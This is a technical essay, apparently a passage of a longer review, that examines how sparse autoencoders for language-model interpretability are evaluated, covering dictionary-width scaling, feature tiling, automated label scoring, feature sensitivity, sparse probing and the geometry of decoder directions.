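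Feature splitting is the familiar case of a larger dictionary giving a finer description. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which a small SAE has one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) and a larger one has separate features for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. The loss falls whether the language model uses these distinctions or they are only convenient ways to divide one variable.

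In a small network, it is easier to tell whether a larger dictionary is finding more meaningful features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even, for three separate sets of bits. These tasks limit how many meaningful features there can be. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew from half the hidden dimension to 16 times it, though a penalty of 10 suppressed features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept rising at every width tested. A growing count can therefore result from the choice of penalty, which is harder to detect in a language model because nobody knows how many meaningful features it has.

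### Tiling a curved variable

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how bad this could get. They treat the dictionary as a budget of N features that training divides among the model's variables. Variable i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ features. If each SAE feature serves only one variable, and different variables occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, the expected loss is

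$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where Lᵢ is the loss on variable i alone, including the sparsity penalty. Real SAEs violate both assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, but the assumptions reduce training to a question of allocation.

Suppose first that every variable is either present or absent, and lies along one direction. Without an SAE feature, its loss is 1. With one feature, the reconstruction is perfect and only the penalty λ remains, so a second feature gains nothing. It is therefore best to give one feature to each of the N most common variables, and every increase in width discovers new ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common variable falls as i^(−(1+α)), the loss that width can still remove falls as N^(−α), a power law of the kind researchers observe.

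Suppose one variable is a point on a circle, which could represent the hour of the day. Four SAE features pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly. A point at 45 degrees needs two of them, each with an activation of 0.71, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. If four more features point along the diagonals, one feature with an activation of 1 reconstructs the same point with a penalty of λ. The extra features lower the loss even though the first four already represented the circle. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of features grew into the dozens, with each feature active on a smaller arc. They call this tiling. A curved set of points like this circle is called a manifold.

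When a dictionary grows, training can use an added feature as another tile instead of using it to represent an undiscovered variable. In an invented example, the circle is present on 10% of tokens, and one more tile would lower its loss by 0.01 on those tokens, an average gain of 0.001 per token. An undiscovered on-or-off variable is present on one token in 2,000, and a feature for it would lower its loss from 1 to 0.1 on those tokens. That gain averages 0.00045 per token, less than half as much, so training would add the tile.

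To see what happens at scale, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on every variable fall as a power of the number of features it receives, with exponent −β. The result depends on which exponent is larger:

| Case | Loss falls as | Variables discovered grow as |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N$ |
| β < α | $N^{-\beta}$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide discovers only about five times as many variables, and the fraction of features that count as discoveries shrinks towards zero as width grows. Both cases give a straight line on a log-log plot of loss against width, so a reader who doesn't know α or β independently can't tell from the line which case applies.

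A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's features. In a simulation where only the most common variable was a manifold and all the others were on or off, a dictionary of 100 million features discovered 3 million variables when β was much smaller than α. Nearly all the remaining features were allocated to the manifold.

### Do real SAEs tile?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, and their evidence leans mildly against the worst case.

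To estimate α, they ranked the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on a log-log plot. From this they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which their model does not allow. They also warn that absorption and tiling would themselves distort the frequencies, so this estimate is weak evidence.

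β depends heavily on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same length, β was about 0.05 and the SAEs could use at least 10,000 features before the loss levelled off. When the points' lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two features per dimension, one for each sign. Varying lengths are probably more realistic, since a model can represent something weakly or strongly. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem in practice.

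Extensive tiling should also leave many decoder directions almost parallel to a neighbour. Few features had such a neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to a neighbour, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, the near-duplicate of each such feature was dead. An SAE on an image model had many more near-parallel pairs, but these could simply be duplicates.

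More recently, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs tile manifolds in natural settings as well as synthetic ones, often with scattered features that each detect a small region. This makes tiling harder to dismiss altogether, but whether a scaling plot misleads depends on how much of a large dictionary tiling uses up.

### Quality against width in SAEBench

Other measures of quality may help if loss is ambiguous. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features for seven architectures. For every architecture, wider dictionaries generally scored higher on loss recovered and on automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model predicts a feature's activity from a written label.

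Feature absorption, measured on first-letter spelling tasks, got worse for all architectures as dictionaries grew, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier also became less effective for most architectures, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved at it.

Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of features the test disables and still found worse scores at larger widths for the non-hierarchical designs. The second result therefore seems to reflect more than the use of a fixed number, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. They suspect the cause is feature splitting, which spreads a concept over more features than the test disables and which nested training would limit. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

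Each point in Karvonen and colleagues' scaling plot is an average over all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Architectures that cannot set L0 directly end up with different values inside that range. Suppose one architecture's narrow SAEs have L0 values of 50 and 100, and its wide ones have 90 and 180. The average loss recovered would rise with width even if width had no effect, because denser SAEs reconstruct better. Karvonen and colleagues advise against using the plot to compare architectures, and they also report the results at every L0. Those separate results are a safer basis for claims about width too.

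Second, every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens. Compute per token grows in proportion to width, so the widest SAEs used 16 times as much compute as the narrowest. With the same compute as the narrowest, they would have been trained on only about 31 million tokens each. The plot therefore shows what width adds when the data are fixed, and someone with fixed compute needs a different plot.

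Part of the decline in the widest SAEs could be undertraining, even though every dictionary was trained on the same amount of data. At an L0 of 80, a feature in the narrowest dictionary fires about 10 million times on average during training, compared with 600,000 times in the widest. Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that a dictionary 16 times as wide needs five or six times as many tokens to converge. Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores had almost levelled off by 50 million tokens, but they checked this only at the middle width and suggest that larger dictionaries may be worth training for longer.

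A wider dictionary may not even improve reconstruction. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,000 features restored the model's performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0. In one layer, the wider SAEs also had unusually low explained variance. He and colleagues suggest feature splitting and absorption as causes. But a wide dictionary could copy the narrow one and leave its other features unused, so if it explains less variance at the same L0, training failed to find a solution as good as the narrow one.

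### New activations or repeated ones?

The number of training tokens also doesn't show how many activations were unique. Researchers can compute fresh activations for every training step, or store a smaller set and go through it many times. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fixed the total number of presentations and varied how many activations were unique.

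Training repeatedly on the same stored activations can improve the fit to them, but it can't add variables that are missing from the set. If a variable is present on a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, a set of U activations misses it with probability (1−p)^U. For a variable present once in 10 million tokens, this probability is about 14% with 20 million activations and practically zero with 160 million.

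The main experiment used 96 BatchTopK SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at an L0 of 32. The table gives the best explained variance for each width and training budget. The last column gives the smallest set of unique activations that came within half a percentage point of the best score at the largest budget.

| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens | Unique activations needed |
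|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 20 million |
| 32k | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 40 million |
| 64k | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 80 million |
| 128k | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 160 million |

An SAE needs roughly 1,200 unique activations per feature, so the number needed doubles when the width doubles. Beyond that point, repeating activations works almost as well as using fresh ones. For the narrowest SAE, using 20 million activations 64 times works nearly as well as using 1.28 billion fresh ones, and takes about 150 gigabytes of storage instead of almost 10 terabytes.

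The table also shows that the measured effect of width depends on the token budget. Going from 16k to 128k features adds 3.4 percentage points after 128 million tokens and about twice as much, 6.7 points, after 1.28 billion. Both are fair measurements of the effect of width at fixed data.

Koriagin and colleagues summarise the 96 runs with a law for explained variance (EV):

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-a} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-b}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

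D is the width, U the number of unique activations and R the number of times training repeats each one. The second formula discounts repetitions, so the effective amount of data stops growing once R is well above R\*. Each doubling of the width lowers R\* by about 31%, so wider dictionaries benefit less from repetition. The fitted ceiling E∞ is 76%, so this law also predicts that some variance will remain unexplained at this L0 however wide the dictionary becomes.

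The same levelling-off appeared in two other layers, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on mathematical text and Python code. The exact thresholds are less certain because each run in the main experiment used a single random seed, neighbouring set sizes differ by a factor of two, and halving the tolerance doubles the required set size for three of the four widths at 640 million tokens.

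A plateau in explained variance is also weak evidence about rare variables, because they contribute little to the variance. A variable present once in 100 million tokens would be missing from a set of 20 million activations about 82% of the time, and its absence would hardly change the score. More varied data did not improve every metric. Absorption rose with the number of unique activations for the 32k and 64k dictionaries, while k-sparse probing stayed nearly flat.

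### A plot that could support the claim

To support the claim that larger dictionaries find more features, a scaling plot has to show how many features each dictionary finds. With synthetic activations, researchers can count the known directions that each SAE recovers. With a language model, they could fix a list of concepts before training, measure how often each one appears in text, and test on unseen text whether any SAE feature tracks it. They could then plot the share of concepts that have such a feature against concept frequency, with one curve for each dictionary width.

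If wider dictionaries learn new variables in order from most to least frequent, as the on-or-off model predicts, each curve should extend to rarer concepts than the last. Michaud and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet in which features for concepts appeared roughly in this order. If the extra features instead mostly tile or split variables that a smaller SAE already represented, the curves would nearly coincide while the loss kept falling.

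The search for matching features should be repeated with shuffled concept labels, because a wider dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match. The SAEs should also be compared at the same L0, preferably at several values plotted separately. Training with at least two budgets would show whether the widest SAEs are still improving, and training with several seeds would show how much of a gap is noise. The plot should report the number of live features and unique activations for every point.

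## Does a feature respond to the concept its label names?

A reconstruction score doesn't depend on what the features mean. To learn what a feature means, researchers read text on which it is active, write a short label and check the label against more text. The figure that most papers include shows some of the cases where a feature is active on unrelated text, but none of the cases where it is inactive on text that fits the label.

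### What a page of examples shows

The figure for this question is a dashboard, a page that lists the passages where one feature was most active and highlights the active tokens. In an invented example, a feature labelled "French text" is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, and its dashboard shows the top 20.

| Activation | Tokens | Share that are French |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 100% |
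| 4 to 8 | 900 | 90% |
| 0 to 4 | 9,000 | 30% |

All 20 passages on the dashboard are French, but only 36% of the tokens that activate the feature are French. The dashboard shows a non-random sample of 0.2% of the feature's activity.

An activation histogram, which plots how many tokens fall at each strength, would show that the top 20 come from a thin tail. It can't show what the other tokens are, so a good dashboard also prints examples from every range of strength. A common compromise is to sample passages with probability proportional to their activation. In the example, if we treat every activation as the midpoint of its range, such a sample would be about 46% French, enough to expose the problem.

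Weak activations are so numerous here that the weakest range supplies about 74% of the feature's total activation. This is a reason not to dismiss them as probable noise that adds little to the reconstruction.

Even a dashboard that covers every activation strength shows only text on which the feature is active, so the dashboard for a feature labeled "French" omits any French sentences on which the feature is inactive.

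### How automated scoring works

Nobody can read dashboards for a dictionary of 65,000 features, so researchers have a language model write the labels and test them. This is automated interpretability scoring. Karvonen and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They sample 1,000 live features and run two million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, in sequences of 128 tokens.
2. For each feature, they show GPT-4o-mini the sequences with the highest activations and some sampled in proportion to activation. The active tokens carry marks, and GPT-4o-mini writes a label.
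3. They assemble a test of 14 unmarked sequences in random order. Two have very high activations, two come from the proportional sampling, and ten are random.
4. A judge, also a language model, reads the label and predicts which of the 14 sequences activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

The test has to use different text from the examples used to write the label, since otherwise a label that merely lists those examples would score well.

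If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10 out of 14 on this test, or 71%, so a score of 80% is only 9 percentage points above that baseline. Four active sequences are also too few to reliably show everything a feature responds to. If 90% of a feature's activations fall on French and 10% on legal citations, four active sequences drawn at random would all be French about 66% of the time, and the label "French text" would pass despite omitting the citations.

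The random sequences are also easy to reject. If most of them are English, the label "a European language other than English" scores as well as "French text". Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for hard negatives, texts that resemble the labeled concept but that the label excludes. For this feature, these could be Spanish sentences and English sentences about Paris. They also describe a test for "descriptive collision", which checks whether the same label fits unrelated features.

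A high score also does not show that the language model learned the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, SAEs on untrained models reach average scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with random baselines for a related reason. A label that correctly predicts when a feature is active may still be wrong about the effect of steering with that feature.

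### Accuracy on rare features

Accuracy on a balanced test is misleading because most features are active on very few tokens. Suppose a judge given the label "French text" predicts "active" for 90% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 10% of those on which it isn't. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the judge is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose the feature is active on one token in a thousand. In a million tokens, the counts are:

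| | Judge predicts "active" | Judge predicts "inactive" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 99,900 | 899,100 |

The judge predicts "active" 100,800 times and is right 900 times, so its precision (the share of "active" predictions that are correct) is 0.9%. Raising precision to even 50% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.09%. Ten random sequences per feature are too few to measure a rate that low, since a judge with a 10% false-alarm rate still gets all ten right about 35% of the time.

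Scoring whole sequences instead of individual tokens reduces the problem. If the feature's activations occurred independently across tokens, about 12% of 128-token sequences would contain at least one, and the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 55%. Testing a claim about individual tokens still requires the token-level precision.

If the judge applies the label correctly, the same table also shows how well the feature detects French. Of the 1,000 tokens that activate the feature, 900 fit the label, so the feature's precision is 90%. The feature is active on 900 of the 100,800 tokens that fit the label, so its sensitivity is 0.9%. Papers that report "precision" should therefore state whether they mean the precision of the judge's predictions, which is 0.9% here, or that of the feature's activity, which is 90%.

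The table can't show whether the low figure is due to the feature or its label. The feature may detect French text unreliably, or it may respond reliably to something narrower, such as French recipes, in which case the label "French text" is too broad.

### Is the feature active on new text that fits?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a clear case of low sensitivity. One feature of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B has the automatically generated label "mentions of living rooms", and it almost perfectly separates English sentences that contain the phrase "living room" from those that don't. They had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was less active on every translation than on the English phrase, and it did not activate at all on the French one. A more accurate label would be "the English phrase 'living room'".

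In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test features without using labels, because a test that starts from a label can't separate the label's faults from the feature's. They collect 15 passages that activate a feature, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties, run these texts through the model, and record the fraction that activate the feature.

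Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity in an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. The 82 are 6% of the group, though Tian and colleagues call them "many", and some may have scored low by chance. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so one that is active on 70% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. The 23 lowest scores are much harder to explain by chance.

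The generated texts could also have been poor imitations. To check, human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real passages, compared with 83% of the real activating passages mixed in as a control. The failures therefore seem to be due to the features rather than the quality of the texts.

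Average feature sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven architectures that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity.

These averages exclude 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that had fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, or that often stopped activating when they cut its passages down to short snippets. The remaining features are more common and probably simpler than average, so the figures provide little evidence about the rare, context-dependent features that people often build wide dictionaries to find.

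### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

A September 2026 preprint tests sensitivity with paraphrases and reaches a less comfortable result about L0. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of feature i as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

where A_i(x) is 1 if the feature is active on text x, and Para(x) is a set of paraphrases of x. In words, they take the texts on which the feature is active, reword them, and measure how often it stays active.

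The table's results come from TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 with every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of k, the number of features the SAE keeps. The table averages over the widths. "Rare" features are active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors. A text has a crowded cutoff if the scores of the last feature kept and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01.

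| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as k grew, with the MSE of the widest SAE falling from 1.35 to 0.89, so someone who used a sparsity–fidelity plot to pick a larger k for its lower error would unknowingly get less reliable rare features.

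The cutoff seems to be the cause. A TopK SAE with k = 128 keeps the feature ranked 128th and zeroes the one ranked 129th, however close their scores are. One rare feature in the experiment was ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning, the feature dropped to 155th and became inactive. Across the experiment, the active features closest to the cutoff became inactive under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

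Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that keeps a text's active features ranked above their nearest competing features on its paraphrase. On texts not used to design the penalty, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The benefit hardly carried over to other models, with a gain of 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

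The finding about k appears to contradict Tian and colleagues, who saw sensitivity rise with L0, but both can be right because the tests differ. Tian and colleagues mostly start from a feature's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues count every activation equally. Raising k adds more weak activations near the cutoff, which are the first to disappear when the wording changes.

Results from the paraphrase test may also not carry over fully to ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues measure sensitivity on the average activation over a whole text, while the SAEs learn to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. The studies also differ in what counts as rare. Huang and colleagues' figures exclude features active on only one token in a thousand, whereas Tian and colleagues included features far less common than that.

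A feature should sometimes stop activating when a text is paraphrased. For example, a feature that responds to the word "purchase" should stop activating when "buy" replaces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that a control has to preserve whatever should stay constant according to the label.

### Do the largest features have the worst labels?

An average score gives every feature in the dictionary the same weight, but a few features take up a large share of the activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, an October 2026 preprint, define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation:

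$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on a token. If only two features are active, at 3 and 2, their dominance is 60% and 40%. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which have between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supply 7.8% of the activation on a token. If the labels of those ten are wrong, the SAE's average score will barely change, but many explanations that use the SAE will be wrong.

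They argue that if researchers explain a model's output by attributing it to a list of features, each feature should be an "atomic interpretable unit", something a person can understand without breaking it down further. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one. A feature that mixes concepts is polysemantic, and two features that represent the same concept are redundant.

Zhang and Wang measure polysemanticity by replacing the yes-or-no question of automated scoring with a ranking task. They show a judge three texts that activate the feature at low, medium and high levels, and ask it to order them by activation using only the feature's label. The score is the share of trials in which the judge orders all three correctly, so random guessing scores about 17%.

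They give two reasons for the change. First, suppose a feature is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random test set will probably contain neither, in which case a judge that always answers "inactive" gives even a wrong label a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by putting active sequences into every test. Second, a yes-or-no test ignores how strongly the feature activates. Zhang and Wang built 80 synthetic features and, for each, a false description that swaps the high and medium activations. The ranking test scored the true description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

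The ranking test covered more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This gap remained with longer labels, with a different judge, and when the comparison was restricted to features of similar frequency. However, it is small and varies by architecture. It was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs, 5.1 for TopK and 4.0 for Matryoshka, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, perhaps because the ones tested had a high L0.

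The ranking test is also hard for reasons other than polysemanticity. A label such as "French text" may be correct and still not help predict which of three French sentences activates the feature most.

Zhang and Wang measure redundancy by counting pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They use decoder directions because the decoder determines what a feature adds to the activation, while the encoder only determines when the feature adds it. Features in the most dominant quarter belong to about 1.64 times as many of these pairs as the average active feature.

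This difference allows a failure that the paper calls feature sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times, so their dashboards would look quite different. But their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount. The labels describe only when each feature is active, so they don't show that the two have similar effects.

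Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but their measure doesn't establish this. A large activation makes a feature a large part of the reconstruction, even if it has no effect on later layers.

### k-sparse probing

The tests so far start from a feature and ask what it responds to. One can also start from a concept and ask whether the dictionary has a feature for it. In k-sparse probing, researchers take texts that people have already labelled, for instance as French or not French, and classify them using only k features. Karvonen and colleagues proceed in five steps:

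1. They run 4,000 labelled training texts through the model and the SAE.
2. They average each feature's activation over the tokens of each text.
3. They compute each feature's mean on the texts with the concept and on those without it, and keep the k features with the largest difference.
4. They train a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum with a threshold, on those k numbers.
5. They measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

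They repeat this for 35 yes-or-no tasks, including language, profession, product category and programming language, with k set to 1, 2 and 5.

The claim that the score supports depends on k, the number of features the probe uses. Suppose one feature is active on all French news, another is active on all French fiction, and neither is active on anything else. The test set has 50 texts of each kind and 100 texts in other languages. With k = 1, the probe correctly classifies half of the French texts and all of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. With k = 2, it classifies every text correctly. The dictionary contains the information, but it has no single feature for French. Only k = 1 tests the claim that one feature matches one concept. As k grows, the score measures how much information the dictionary preserves, so even a dictionary of uninterpretable features could score well.

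Selecting features by the difference in means can favor features with large activations over better detectors. A feature that always activates at 1 on French texts and at 0 elsewhere detects French perfectly, with a difference of 1. A feature that averages 12 on French texts and 10 elsewhere may be a poor detector, but its difference is 2, so it ranks higher. Karvonen and colleagues chose the method because earlier work had found it about as good as more complex ones.

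All the tested SAEs clearly beat the baseline score of 0.65, which came from applying the same procedure to the raw entries of the activation. This supports the original case for SAEs over single neurons, even though the SAEs' scores differ little from one another.

A high probing score doesn't show that a feature's label is correct. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identifies places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label is "names of researchers and scientific authors". The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The problem in this case was the label rather than the feature. They also found that a feature labelled as responding to strings of numbers was the best at recognising headlines from the Obama administration, with an AUC of 0.782, probably because of a quirk in the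 dataset.

### Do SAE probes beat ordinary ones?

A single entry of the raw activation is a weak baseline, because anyone with labelled examples can train a probe on the whole activation without using an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues had reason to expect that SAEs would still do better in difficult conditions. If each feature represents one concept, a probe restricted to a few features should fit less noise.

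They tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared SAE probes that used 16 or 128 features against logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard classifiers.

With this many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will score best on some dataset by chance, so picking winners by test score is misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues instead pick the best method for each dataset using validation data, and check whether adding SAE probes to the options improves the test score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other.

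Validation data can't guide the choice of probe when the labels are noisy or the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, so an SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression in those conditions. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often worse when the test texts differed. The living-room feature shows how this second result happens, since its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations.

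Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. Much depends on how each method combines the tokens of a text:

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Each feature's maximum over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

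Most of the SAE gain in the middle row comes from letting only the SAE method use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly fooled the researchers but disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

They also point out that even a dictionary of the true model variables might give a probe only a slight advantage, because ordinary probes are already good. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs for classification than against the features themselves.

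A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a safety-relevant task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on their post, adds that the test prompts used new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and that ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly. The SAE probes did worse. The team said it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research for the moment, partly because of this result. The two projects aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

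### What about concepts nobody has named?

Defenders of SAEs can argue that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Unlike an ordinary probe, an SAE doesn't need anyone to name a concept or label examples of it, so it might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. A score on 113 known concepts wouldn't measure this. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept the distinction, citing Peng and colleagues (2025), and note that a reusable vocabulary of features can support exploration even if it doesn't improve prediction on a task chosen in advance.

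The reply is sound, but it only explains why the negative results don't settle the matter. It doesn't show that SAEs discover much. Kantamneni and colleagues have a little direct evidence. One of their datasets contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that separates the two with an AUC of 0.82 responds mostly to full stops, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts end in one more often, a property nobody had labelled. But their ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset.

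The second case is more favourable to SAEs. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was active on many sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical but that read as ungrammatical. The ordinary probe flagged such sentences too. A vote among three language models differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of 1,000 CoLA sentences. On those disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than the probe did. This makes sense because the probe learned the errors in CoLA's labels, while the SAE was not trained on the labels.

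In both cases, though, the ordinary probe could start from an existing labelled dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that such a probe yields only one broad direction, while an SAE can split the same signal into several parts that can be inspected. In a proper test of discovery, experimenters would hide a property in a model or dataset, give one group of researchers an SAE and another simpler tools, and count what each group finds, including false leads.

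Low recall matters less when a feature is used to discover a concept than when it is used to detect one. A feature that is active on only a tenth of the relevant texts is a bad detector, but it may be enough for a researcher to notice the concept, collect labelled examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it. Low precision does more harm in discovery, because a researcher who reads only the texts that activate the feature most strongly may go looking for a concept that the feature doesn't represent.

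## What do maps and angles of feature directions show?

Every SAE feature has a decoder direction as well as a pattern of activity. Researchers compare these directions to argue that a dictionary has meaningful geometry, in which related concepts lie close together, analogies form parallelograms and the days of the week form a circle. Most such patterns are too strong to be chance. But two directions can be close for reasons that have little to do with meaning, and a two-dimensional map of them adds further distortions.

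### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Features A and B from the first worked example, with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), have a cosine similarity of 0.48.

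In three dimensions, 0.48 is unremarkable. In thousands of dimensions it would be extraordinary for random directions, because almost all of them are nearly perpendicular. The typical cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is 1/√d, and the largest cosine between a given vector and N random ones is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

For 16,384 features and the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, these values are about 0.02 and 0.09. The most similar pair in the whole dictionary is chosen from far more pairs, so its expected cosine is higher, about 0.13.

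For *Llama Scope*, a public suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) simulated random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The most similar pair had a cosine of 0.09 among 32,768 directions and 0.10 among 131,072. Trained dictionaries are well above this level. Michaud and colleagues plotted each Gemma Scope feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour, and the cosines were much higher than random directions would give.

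### A fairer random comparison

That result shows only that decoder directions aren't spread evenly in all directions. We shouldn't expect them to be, because the activations they reconstruct vary far more along some directions than others. If every decoder direction had a component of 0.3 along one shared direction, that alone would give the average pair a cosine of 0.09, whatever the features meant.

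Uneven variance has a similar effect even without a shared component. For random vectors whose variances along perpendicular axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the typical cosine is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

This equals 1/√d if all the variances are the same. If half of the total variance is instead spread over 20 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and the other half over the rest, the typical cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.11. An ordinary pair of unrelated vectors then has a higher cosine than the simple formula predicts for the nearest of 16,384 neighbours.

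A stricter comparison uses random vectors with the same mean and covariance as either the model's activations or the SAE's decoder directions. Matching the activations tests whether the SAE's directions are closer together than the data alone would make them. Matching the decoder directions tests for finer structure, such as tight clusters.

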